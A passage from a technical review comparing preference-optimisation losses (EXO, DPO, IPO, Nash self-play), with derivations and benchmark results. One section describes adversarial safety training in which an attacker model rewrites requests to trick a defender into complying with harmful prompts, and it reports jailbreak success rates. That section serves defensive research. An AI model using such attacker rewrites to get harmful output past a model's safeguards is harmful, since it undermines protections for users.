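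Ji and colleagues compared EXO with DPO on pairs using the same learning rate, batch size, number of passes and coefficient, but they smoothed only EXO's labels. In principle, this gave EXO a finite target margin and left DPO without one. However, smoothing DPO's labels with ε = 0.001 would have changed its slope by 0.001 everywhere, which is negligible for most of a one-pass run. Any difference in their results is therefore much more likely to come from the shape of the loss than from the target margin.

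### Where the loss is convex

A convex loss curves upwards everywhere, so that any local minimum is also the global one. DPO's and IPO's losses are convex in the margin. EXO's has the second derivative

σ(z)σ(−z)[1 − tanh(z/2)(z − z*)],

which is positive only between about z = −0.28 and z = 7.91 when ε = 0.001. At β_π = 0.5, this is a range of margins from −0.56 to 15.8. Outside it, the loss flattens towards a ceiling of −log ε = 6.9 on the left and towards 0.001 on the right.

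The loss on a single pair still has only one minimum, because its slope changes sign only once. The total loss over several pairs that share parameters can have more. Suppose one parameter t sets z = t for one pair and z = −2t for another, so that improving either makes the other worse. DPO's total loss has one minimum, at t = −0.42. EXO's has two, at t = −0.73 and near t = 6.9. At the second, the first pair has reached its target and the other has z of nearly −14, where its loss is almost flat.

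Training from t = 0 reaches the first minimum, the lower of the two (4.85 against 6.9). If earlier batches had moved t to 3, training would end at the other one. The order of the data can therefore affect EXO's result even in a problem where DPO has a unique optimum. In a neural network, none of the three losses is convex in the parameters, so data order can affect all of them, and EXO differs from the other two only in degree.

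### One formula for smoothed DPO and EXO

Han and colleagues write both losses as cases of a single formula:

(1 − ε) f(σ(z)/(1 − ε)) + ε f(σ(−z)/ε),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives smoothed DPO up to a constant, and it becomes plain DPO as ε goes to zero. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives EXO. Each f defines a divergence between the policy's probabilities and the label, and a divergence is smallest when the two match. With unanimous labels, every member of the family therefore has its minimum at z*, and f determines how strongly training pulls a pair towards it.

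The family includes compromises between the two. The α-divergence loss approaches EXO's as its parameter α goes to 0 and smoothed DPO's as α goes to 1. Jeffrey's divergence adds the two KL divergences, so its slope is the sum of theirs. At z = −5 the slope is −1.07, which restores the strong correction that EXO lacks there, and at z = 0 it is −2.23, even steeper than EXO's.

### A reversed formula in a handbook

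Anyone implementing EXO from a secondary source should check the sign of the margin. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a handbook from June 2026, gives an approximate EXO loss that looks like DPO's with the policy and the reference policy exchanged:

−log σ(β log[π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w)] − β log[π_ref(y_l)/π(y_l)]).

Inverting both ratios changes the sign of both logarithms, so this equals −log σ(−βh), which is DPO's loss with the labels reversed. For "blue" and "green" at β = 0.1, DPO's loss fell from 0.693 to 0.598 as the policy moved towards "blue", whereas the handbook's loss rises to 0.798. Minimising the handbook's loss would make "green" ever more likely relative to "blue", with no finite margin at which to stop.

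The mistake probably comes from the phrase "reverse KL". Reversing the divergence swaps the trained policy and its target, which for a pair is the smoothed label. The reference policy stays in the denominator of both log-ratios. At h = 0 the correct loss has a slope of −z*/4, so gradient descent widens the margin, as it does with DPO.

In a worked example for DPO, Roitman also writes that the margin stabilises around 1/(2β). This is IPO's target margin, not DPO's, as the handbook's own chapter on IPO explains.

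### EXO in software

TRL offers EXO's pair loss as "exo_pair". When TRL's latest stable release was 1.10.0, Hugging Face listed it among 15 loss types for its DPO trainer. The trainer works with two responses per prompt, so it does not cover EXO's general loss on K responses.

The default settings do not suit EXO. Users must set the label smoothing parameter themselves, because it defaults to 0, where the loss is infinite. The coefficient beta, which serves as β_π here, defaults to 0.1. With the recommended smoothing of 0.001, this default gives a target margin of 69, as in Ji and colleagues' sentiment task. Matching the margin of 13.8 in their other tasks requires a beta of 0.5.

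Another setting, f_divergence_type, controls how the trainer measures the policy's distance from the reference policy. Its default is "reverse_kl", so it is easy to mistake for the choice between EXO and DPO, but plain DPO also uses the reverse KL for this distance. The loss type determines the KL direction that separates EXO from DPO.

Smoothed DPO has become harder to find. Older documentation from Hugging Face offered it through the smoothing parameter of the ordinary DPO loss, but the newer version mentions that parameter only for EXO and for Robust DPO. Robust DPO is not a substitute. In the form that Roitman gives, it subtracts the loss on the flipped label where smoothed DPO adds it:

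[−(1 − ε) log σ(z) + ε log σ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

The slope of Robust DPO's loss is σ(z) − (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε), which is negative for every z. At ε = 0.1 it never rises above −0.125, so on unanimous labels Robust DPO keeps widening the margin even when plain DPO's slope is close to zero. The loss is designed so that, if a tenth of the labels are flipped, it equals on average DPO's loss on clean labels. But a developer who raises the smoothing parameter ε to get a finite target margin will instead make Robust DPO widen the margin more strongly.

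EasyDeL, another training library, also lists "exo_pair" among its DPO losses, and its smoothing parameter has the same default of 0.

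## More than two responses, cyclic preferences and fresh samples

In the losses described so far, people or reward models judge responses singly or in pairs, and the responses come from a model that stays fixed during training. Some later methods label whole groups of responses, and some sample new responses as the policy changes. Fresh samples matter most for cyclic preferences, which no reward can represent.

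### Labels on groups of responses

Nobody prefers 3 to 5 as a random digit, but people can prefer a varied set of digits to a set of sevens. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, therefore attach the label to a group. They compare a preferred group of k responses with a rejected group of k. Let u(y) be log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], as before, and let ū_w and ū_l be its averages over the two groups. Multi-sample IPO (mIPO) minimises

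(ū_w − ū_l − 1/(2τ))²,

and multi-sample DPO (mDPO) minimises −log σ(β(ū_w − ū_l)). At k = 1 these are IPO and DPO.

EXO's loss also takes several responses, but a reward model scores each one separately, and the loss sets a target margin for each pair. mIPO instead sets a single target for the difference between two groups of responses. All ten digits should get the same reward, so EXO would leave the model's most frequent digit as frequent as before.

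Each group of k responses is only a sample from its distribution, and this inflates the squared loss. The mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance, so the loss is too high by (σ_w² + σ_l²)/k on average, where σ_w² and σ_l² are the variances of u within the preferred and rejected distributions. Wang and colleagues subtract an estimate of this excess, which makes the loss unbiased. Suppose k = 2, and u is 1 and 3 for the preferred responses and −1 for both rejected ones. At τ = 0.1 the uncorrected loss is (2 + 1 − 5)² = 4. The sample variances are 2 and 0, so the corrected loss is 4 − 2/2 = 3. mDPO has no such simple correction because its loss isn't a square, so its estimate stays biased, though less so as k grows.

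Ordinary IPO on single pairs from the same two groups leaves both variances in the loss, so it trains the model to change the probability of every response in a group by the same factor, which mIPO doesn't require.

However, mIPO still gives each response its own score u(y) and averages the scores, so it rewards responses that are more common in preferred groups than in rejected ones and can't reward variety itself. Suppose the starting model answers 7 with probability 0.55 and each other digit with probability 0.05, the rejected groups have the same frequencies, and the preferred groups are uniform. If the other nine digits stay equally likely, the loss is smallest when each of their scores exceeds the score of 7 by 1/(0.9τ). At τ = 0.46 this makes the model uniform, but at τ = 0.1 it makes 7 about 6,000 times less likely than any other digit.

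For this task, Wang and colleagues added a log-likelihood term to every method's loss, because without it the model tended to give numbers outside the requested range. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,000 pairs of groups and compared how evenly the models spread their answers on 100 test prompts. mIPO beat IPO 95% of the time, and mDPO beat DPO 80% of the time.

They also trained models to write fiction and used KL divergence to measure how far the mix of genres was from uniform. The divergence fell from 0.125 with IPO to 0.094 with mIPO at k = 3 and 0.050 at k = 5. It was 0.170 with DPO, and with mDPO it was 0.126 at k = 3 and 0.142 at k = 5, so larger groups didn't always help. In a test on images of people at work, the chance that two pictures showed different genders rose from 0.11 for the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.28 with DPO and 0.35 with mDPO. Plain supervised fine-tuning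 reached 0.32, more than DPO.

Groups can also make up for poor labels, which is their main benefit for ordinary quality judgements. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues labelled every response from Llama 3 70B as better than every response from Llama 3 8B. Such labels are often wrong for single pairs of responses, but less often for the average quality of two groups. If response quality follows a bell curve and the larger model wins 60% of single comparisons, its average over five responses will be higher than the smaller model's 71% of the time. Models trained on these labels with k = 2 or 3 beat those trained with k = 1. When GPT-4o labelled the data instead, the models were better overall, and larger groups had no clear advantage.

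Processing more responses makes each training step slower. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024), which also extends DPO to sets of responses, reports that its method beat DPO on Mistral 7B even when both had the same training time.

### A cycle of preferences

Suppose three people rank three responses as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each person is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, note that psychologists have also found cycles in individuals' judgements.

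IPO gives each response a single number, its average win rate. With a uniform sampling distribution μ, A's average win rate is (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2, and B and C have the same. IPO therefore returns the reference policy, as DPO does.

If μ is not uniform, IPO does favour some responses over others, but only according to their average win rates against μ. Suppose μ and π_ref both give A a probability of 0.90 and B and C 0.05 each. The average win rates are 0.50 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.64 for C. With a small τ, IPO moves nearly all the probability to C, even though most people prefer B to C and μ is no longer in use once the trained policy replaces it.

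### A game against the current policy

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the fixed opponent with a second player. Each player chooses a policy, and its payoff is the probability that its response beats the other's, minus τ times its own policy's KL divergence from π_ref, plus τ times the other policy's divergence from π_ref. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can increase its payoff by changing only its own policy. The game is symmetric, so it has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy.

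If one player's policy stays fixed at μ, the other's best reply is exactly IPO's optimal policy. In the equilibrium the policy must be the best reply to itself:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

where P(y ≻ π) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from π. Since π is on both sides, this is a condition to check, not a formula for computing π directly. The table solves it numerically for the cycle, with the same reference policy as above.

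| Policy | A | B | C | Best win rate of any response against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 (C) |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.63 (C) |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.63 (C) |
| IPO, τ = 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | above 0.99 | 0.67 (B) |
| Equilibrium, τ = 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.51 (C) |

At τ = 0.1 the penalty keeps both policies near the reference, and the choice of opponent hardly matters. At τ = 0.01 the equilibrium mixes the three responses almost evenly, so no response beats it by much.

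Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, show that IPO can find this equilibrium if it trains on fresh samples rather than a fixed data set. This version, online IPO, draws both responses from the current policy, and a trained preference model labels them. The loss is the same, and its gradient is computed as if the responses came from a fixed data set.

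For any fixed μ, IPO's gradient is known to be zero only at the best reply to μ. In online IPO, μ is π itself, so the gradient is zero only where π is the best reply to itself, which is the equilibrium.

The two methods also agree before training reaches that point. Write v(y) = u(y) − P(y ≻ π)/τ. The gradient of the expected loss is

2E[(v(y) − v(y'))(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y'))].

Multiplying out gives two terms in which v and the gradient belong to the same response, and two in which they belong to different responses. The last two average to zero because the responses are drawn independently and ∇log π(y) has mean zero under π. That leaves 4E[v(y)∇log π(y)], which is a negative multiple of the gradient of the player's payoff. So a descent step on the online IPO loss is, on average, a self-play step, which improves the policy against a copy of itself.

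Online DPO doesn't have this property. With two responses, each method has the same optimal margin as on a fixed data set. Calandriello and colleagues prove that, at equal coefficients, the two methods agree only when people are evenly split. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF's optimal policy is a stationary point of online DPO.

### Reaching the equilibrium

Training may not reach the point where the gradient is zero. Suppose a developer ran ordinary IPO on the cycle to its optimum at τ = 0.01, sampled new pairs from the result, and repeated this. The policy would move from C to B, then to A, then back to C, without settling. Online IPO updates the opponent after every step, so the policy changes more gradually.

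Tiapkin and colleagues prove that online IPO converges if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. For a policy with one parameter per response, the number of updates needed to reach accuracy ε then grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, and the number of comparisons to 1/ε². They don't know whether the condition on the penalty is necessary, but in a simulated game that no Bradley-Terry model fits, online IPO sometimes moved away from the equilibrium during training.

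To steady the process, the method, called Nash Prox, also penalises the policy for moving away from a running average of its own earlier weights. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, with a larger Gemma model as the judge, it won 56.3% of comparisons with online IPO and 53.4% with online DPO.

### Mixing in the reference policy

Calandriello and colleagues had earlier proposed another way to moderate self-play, which they call IPO-MD after the mirror descent algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. IPO-MD draws both responses from a mixture of the current and reference policies, proportional to

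π(y)^(1−λ) π_ref(y)^λ.

(The paper's symbol for λ is β.) At λ = 0 this is online IPO, and at λ = 1 all the samples come from the reference policy. The loss and the target margin stay the same.

At the end of training, the policy is the best reply to the mixture. Raising that condition to the power 1 − λ and multiplying by π_ref(y)^λ shows that the mixture itself is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − λ). With τ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25, this penalty is 0.133. The older algorithm, Nash-MD, has the same end point. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* proves that Nash-MD's policy approaches the corresponding equilibrium at a rate of 1/T after T steps, in a setting with one parameter per response. Nash-MD updates the policy only on its own responses, while IPO-MD learns from both responses in a pair, neither of which comes from the policy itself.

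Sampling from the exact mixture would require summing over all possible responses. Calandriello and colleagues instead mix the two models' predictions for each next token, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

They tested the methods on summarising news articles. The policy had 770 million parameters. The preference model had 3 billion and was trained on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. They tried five values of τ for each method except the reinforcement learning baseline, trained the best version with three random seeds, and used Google's PaLM 2 to compare each pair of methods on 2,000 prompts. All the methods in the table generated new responses during training.

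| Method | Win rate against online DPO | Against Nash-MD | Against reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8% | 62.1% | 79.1% |
| IPO-MD | 60.0% | 60.8% | 77.8% |
| Online DPO | – | 52.0% | 72.7% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, which is within the variation between seeds, so IPO-MD's mixture brought no gain here. The results are biased against reinforcement learning, because the researchers chose its settings after shorter runs and then, for every other method, selected the checkpoint that scored best against reinforcement learning.

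The experiment also doesn't test the infinite margins that motivated IPO. The preference model gave each pair a probability instead of a single label, so DPO's target margins were finite too. The two methods performed about the same at small τ, and IPO deteriorated faster at larger values, as expected from its stronger regularisation at equal coefficients.

Tiapkin and colleagues found the opposite order. In their tests on Gemma, online IPO won 47.2% of comparisons with online DPO, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The model, the task and the judge all differed from the summarisation study, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the result. The result still shows that online IPO's link to an equilibrium does not guarantee better answers.

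Other self-play methods have kept IPO's squared error. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) says that several, including SPPO, INPO and ONPO, often rely on a squared loss. SPPO uses estimated win rates, while INPO's loss needs only labelled pairs, as IPO's does. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that when responses are sampled from the current policy, training may never include a good response that the policy rarely gives.

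### Safety training as a game

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, apply IPO-MD to a game between two different language models. An attacker rewrites a request, and a defender answers it. The defender should help with harmless requests and deflect harmful ones. The attacker succeeds if the defender deflects a harmless request or complies with a harmful one. Giving the attacker the opposite of the defender's payoff would reward the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish.

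A judge model compares two outputs at a time, and both players learn from the results with a squared loss. Paulus and colleagues sample from a moving average of each model's past weights instead of the original mixture with the reference policy. The reference policy's influence gradually fades in the moving average, but not in the mixture.

They also trained a version called DPO-MD, which uses DPO's loss with the same sampling, and another with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs a numerical score for each response. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B. Arena-Hard measures general usefulness, and the other columns give the share of harmful prompts that succeeded.

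| Training | Arena-Hard | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Do Anything Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5 | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |
| IPO-MD | 64.4 | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| DPO-MD | 61.3 | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO, no moving average | 60.6 | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The IPO and DPO losses performed almost equally well, while removing the moving average made the defender far less safe, so the choice of samples mattered much more here than the choice of loss. The judge's format also mattered, as DPO-MD's figure on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 30.8% when the judge scored responses one at a time. That format may explain part of GRPO's poor result.

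### Win rates under a constraint

Safety can also be treated as a constraint. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines p(y) as the probability that people find a response y more helpful than one sampled from the reference policy, and c(y) as the probability that they find it more harmful. The policy should maximise the average of p(y), minus the usual KL penalty, while keeping the average of c(y) below a threshold.

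A multiplier λ sets the price of harm, so p(y) − λc(y) takes the place of the win rate in IPO's solution. Training has two stages. The first fits an ordinary IPO policy for helpfulness, with margins h_r. The second fits the final policy by minimising

(h_r(y, y') − h(y, y') − λ[c(y) − c(y')]/τ)².

The algorithm then raises λ if the policy is too harmful, lowers it if the harm is below the allowed limit, and repeats the second stage, which uses the form of the IPO loss that contains win rates instead of single labels. Wei and colleagues estimate the win rates by comparing each response with many others from the reference policy.

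Wei and colleagues prove that the loss of helpfulness relative to the best permitted policy, and any excess harm, shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons and of the number of updates to λ. The bounds also contain a factor W, the largest ratio between the trained and reference probabilities of any response. The theory's upper limit on W is above e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1, so the guarantee can be very weak when the policy is free to move far from the reference. A second version of the algorithm, which collects new comparisons during training, removes this factor, but it has been tested only in small simulations. Both proofs assume the policy is a table with a separate entry for each prompt and response.

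On Llama 3 8B, the first version scored 6.2 for helpfulness and 16.1 for harmlessness, as measured by separate reward and cost models. The researchers' own DPO-based method reached at most 3.6 for helpfulness and 13.6 for harmlessness, at different values of λ. The gap can't be attributed to the squared loss alone, because the IPO version also learnt from repeated comparisons of newly sampled responses.

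## Results on language models: win rates, falling likelihoods and over-optimisation

On fixed preference data, EXO beat DPO by wide margins in its developers' own tests. IPO has usually scored below DPO in comparisons by other researchers. Both results are hard to interpret because the same coefficient restrains the policy by a different amount under each loss.

### Film reviews with a known reward

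Ji and colleagues first tested EXO on a task whose true reward they could compute. GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019, continued the openings of film reviews, and the reward was a classifier's log-odds that the result was positive. They labelled training pairs with this reward. In a second version, they fitted a reward model to the pairs and trained the policies on its scores instead.

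At each checkpoint, the policy completed each of 512 openings four times, and the researchers plotted the average true reward against KL(π‖π_ref). This is the fairest comparison in the paper, because moving further from the reference policy is not enough to produce a better result. At the same KL divergence, EXO achieved a higher reward than DPO in both versions of the test, and a higher reward than PPO in the second.

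The second version also varied K, the number of responses per prompt. EXO's results seemed to settle as K rose from 4 to 8. The generalised DPO loss did better at K = 4 than ordinary DPO did on pairs, but got worse at K = 8. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the mean-seeking forward KL. Their explanation fits the earlier example of British and American spellings, where EXO favoured a different policy from the forward KL only once K reached 5.

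The EXO paper also estimates how much probability the optimal policy and the two trained policies gave to each of 256 responses that the reference policy produced from one opening. EXO came close to the optimal policy on the responses that the reference policy found most likely, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones. The pattern was the same for several other openings. But the method covers only responses that the reference policy produces, so it would miss any new kind of response that training had made likely.

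### Summaries, dialogue and instructions

The next tests used human preferences and Pythia 2.8B. The policies learnt to summarise Reddit posts and to give helpful replies in Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared their responses with those of the starting model and with the "chosen" responses, which people had preferred in the data set. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won. "Best of 128" draws 128 responses from the starting model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest.

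| Method | Summaries: against start | Summaries: against chosen | Dialogue: against start | Dialogue: against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% | 58.0% | 37.0% |
| EXO on pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% | 73.0% | 51.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% | 66.5% | 52.0% |
| DPO with a reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |
| EXO with a reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| Best of 128 | 83.5% | 60.0% | 86.0% | 63.0% |

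Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, with one response per prompt, so the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 5 percentage points. GPT-4 judged each comparison twice, with the order swapped. Against the chosen responses, EXO's lead over DPO on pairs is about 3.6 standard errors for summaries, which is unlikely to be chance, but only about 2 for dialogue. The methods rank in the same order under the reward model, which was applied to 512 prompts. There, EXO beat the chosen response 60.1% of the time for summaries and 76.7% for dialogue, compared with 23.7% and 65.1% for DPO.

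EXO's advantage over PPO is less certain. With a reward model, EXO's win rate against the chosen responses was 12 points higher than PPO's on summaries and 8 points higher in dialogue, but both differences are less than two standard errors.

The largest model in the paper was ChatGLM2-6B, a chat model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers collected 83,000 labelled pairs to train its reward model and 49,000 prompts to train the policy. They report that EXO was 10% ahead of its closest competitor when GPT-4 judged and 5% ahead when people did. Three people judged each comparison, but there were only 100 test instructions, so the 5% lead could easily be chance.

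### DPO's coefficient

In all these tests, Ji and colleagues gave DPO and EXO the same coefficients and training settings to make the comparison fair. However, they justify the coefficients with a search on the dialogue task that varied them only for EXO. They ran ten separate trials for PPO on the human preference data.

A coefficient of 0.5 keeps DPO closer to the reference policy than it keeps EXO. If 80% of people prefer y_w, EXO's target margin is about three times DPO's, so DPO would need a β of about 0.17 to match it. The original DPO paper used 0.5 for summaries, but for dialogue 0.5 is five times DPO's default. The win rates for summaries and dialogue were published without KL divergences, so DPO may have scored lower partly because it had moved less from the reference policy.

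This cannot easily explain everything, because EXO also led on film reviews at equal KL divergence, and its lead was largest on summaries, where 0.5 was a normal choice for DPO. Still, the DPO baseline for summaries looks weak. In the original DPO paper, DPO did slightly better than PPO at summarising, but here DPO on pairs was more than 20 points behind. The two papers used different models and compared their output with different summaries, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

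A second search on dialogue is relevant to EXO's theory. In it, Ji and colleagues varied the two coefficients while keeping their product at 0.05.

| β_π | β_r | GPT-4 win rate against start | GPT-4 win rate against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 81.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 83.5% | 60.0% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 76.5% | 52.0% |

Only the last row uses the original RLHF objective exactly, and it has the lowest win rates. The differences are small for a test of only 100 prompts, but they are no evidence that optimising the exact objective helps.

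### Losses between DPO and EXO

Han and colleagues ran a nearly independent check. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the same dialogue pairs with their α-divergence loss, which interpolates between EXO and smoothed DPO. The win rate changed smoothly between the two and was highest at α = 0.1, close to EXO. In their comparison of six divergences, the α-divergence beat DPO's divergence by more than 20% at best.

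These training runs from another group support the ranking of the two losses. But Han and colleagues followed the original experimental protocol, so their choice of coefficient may also have favoured EXO.

They copied the DPO, EXO and PPO figures in their overall comparison of methods from the EXO paper, so the comparison is not a replication. They also copied one figure wrongly. With a reward model, EXO's summaries beat the starting model's 88.5% of the time, but the copied figure is 84.5%. Their own method scored 87.5%, so the error makes it appear to beat EXO when it scored slightly lower.

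The EXO paper does not test IPO, and the larger benchmark comparison that Han and colleagues reprint includes IPO but not EXO, so these results do not show which of the two methods performs better.

### IPO and DPO on 7B and 8B models

Meng, Xia and Chen ran that larger comparison in 2024 to test SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. They used a base and an instruct version of both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The base versions had only been pretrained and fine-tuned on a public set of chats, and were then trained on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. The instruct versions were existing chat models, which were then trained on new responses to UltraFeedback's prompts that a reward model had ranked.

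The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the tested model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate.

Two later papers scored the same trained models again. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) used a different AlpacaEval judge, which agrees with people more often. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 and tested IPO only on the base versions. The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent.

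| Model | IPO, 2024 | DPO, 2024 | IPO, 2025 | DPO, 2025 | IPO, 2026 | DPO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 11.8 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 18.1 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 20.3 | 26.8 | 28.4 | 36.1 | – | – |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 14.4 | 18.2 | 22.5 | 25.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 35.6 | 40.3 | 42.9 | 43.8 | – | 19.5 |

DPO is ahead of IPO in nine of the ten comparisons. But these comparisons use only four trained IPO models, so the later figures show how much the result depends on the judge, not whether it would hold in new training runs. Changing the judge alone cut DPO's lead on Llama 3 8B instruct from 4.7 points to 0.9.

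The raw win rates are closer. With the 2025 judge, IPO was slightly ahead on both Llama models, at 25.5% to 23.9% for the base version and 42.4% to 42.3% for the instruct version. The length correction reversed the order for the base version, which suggests IPO's answers were longer.

Other benchmarks give DPO less of an advantage. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 problem-solving prompts, the 2024 results were as follows.

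| Model | IPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 7.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 16.2% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 17.8% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 30.5% | 32.6% |

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 17% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so IPO's lead on the Llama base model could be due to chance. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the lead shrank to 20.6% against 20.4%. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, GPT-4 rated IPO above DPO on both instruct models in 2024 (7.8 to 7.6 and 8.3 to 8.0) and below it on both base models.

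Each of these IPO models was trained with only one value of τ, so scoring it again cannot show how IPO would have performed with another value. The base models' training data also suited IPO poorly, because UltraFeedback's responses do not come from a single distribution.

How strongly one response is preferred over the other may also matter. Pang and colleagues found that in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, the two responses' ratings differ by less than one point. IPO gives these pairs the same target margin as the clearest ones. In one experiment, the researchers sorted the pairs from clear to close, trained Llama 3 8B with IPO on the clear ones, and used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses in the 7,387 closest pairs. This did better than using IPO on all the pairs. The same change also improved DPO, so the problem with close pairs is not specific to IPO.

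### Why preferred responses become less likely

DPO and IPO can both reduce their loss while the preferred response becomes less likely, and in practice this often happens. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, discuss an argument that it need not be a fault. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before they start, so those responses resemble samples from π_ref. The average change in their log-probability is then roughly

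E_π_ref[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))] = −KL(π_ref‖π),

which is never positive. On this approximation, any change to the policy makes the preferred responses less likely on average. Suppose π_ref gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. One log-probability rises by 0.59 and the other falls by 1.61, an average fall of 0.51.

Rafailov and colleagues compared the average likelihood of preferred responses in held-out data with win rates for Reddit summaries. As the preferred responses became less likely, the win rate first rose and then fell. Some loss of likelihood seems necessary for improvement, but too much lowers the win rate.

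Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in larger models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command R on 62,600 pairs from UltraFeedback and on a private data set of over 100,000 pairs. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, which stops pushing a pair apart once the gap between its responses is large enough. They tested six values of each method's coefficient. For IPO they summed log-probabilities over tokens, as in the original derivation.

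A reward model measured the quality of the models' answers to 433 prompts by estimating the probability that each would beat an answer from another model, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The formula in the paper subtracts the two rewards in the wrong order, which would give the other model's chance of winning. A curve that allowed for a peak fitted the relation between likelihood and quality with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. The best models had middling likelihoods for both the preferred and the rejected responses.

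A wider gap between the two responses did not reliably help either. In runs with very large gaps, the win probability fell after about 1,000 steps, roughly halfway through the data, most clearly for DPO and IPO. IPO's target margin is finite, but a small τ can still make it large enough for this to happen.

### Signs that training has gone too far

Shi and colleagues explain the peak through changes in next-token probabilities. At first, training moves probability from the tokens of the preferred responses to other plausible tokens. The probabilities of the ten most likely tokens become more even, so their entropy rises. The model's answers become more varied, and the win probability goes up.

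Later, the preferred tokens become less likely than the alternatives. A few of those alternatives start to dominate, and the entropy falls. Answers to different prompts keep becoming more varied, but they now include irrelevant or nonsensical words. For DPO and IPO, the entropy often changed direction at about the same time as the win probability.

The hinge loss failed differently. The entropy of the top ten tokens continued to rise, but their combined probability fell, so the model more often picked a token outside the top ten. This can make a model switch languages mid-answer. Shi and colleagues suggest monitoring both quantities and stopping training when they deteriorate.

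The best stopping point also depends on what the model is for. Models that gave the preferred responses a higher likelihood did better on factual questions from the Natural Questions and TriviaQA data sets. Models for which this likelihood fell gave more varied answers, which helped with open-ended prompts up to a point.

Some developers, including Meta for Llama 3.1, add a loss term that rewards a high likelihood for the preferred response. Shi and colleagues tried this with DPO, using three values of β and four weights for the extra term. The term had little effect on the win probability when it hardly changed the likelihood, and it could make the results worse when it raised the likelihood too far. Developers can use the term to control likelihood, but they still have to find out which level is best.

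### Over-optimisation and the bounded margin

Rafailov and colleagues ran the most direct test of what IPO was designed to do. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with seven different coefficients. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the data set, at four checkpoints during a single pass through the training data and again at the end.

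All three losses showed over-optimisation. As the policy moved away from the reference, the win rate rose to a peak and then declined. The runs with the weakest restraint typically did best after a quarter of the data, and then got worse while their KL divergence continued to grow. The win rates fitted a formula that other researchers had found for RLHF:

R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of KL(π‖π_ref).

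The constants a and b are fitted to the data. For positive b, the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, and about the same error as a quadratic in d.

IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other two losses. It ended with a lower KL divergence at the same coefficient, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. This agrees with Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that a bounded target keeps the policy closer to the reference.

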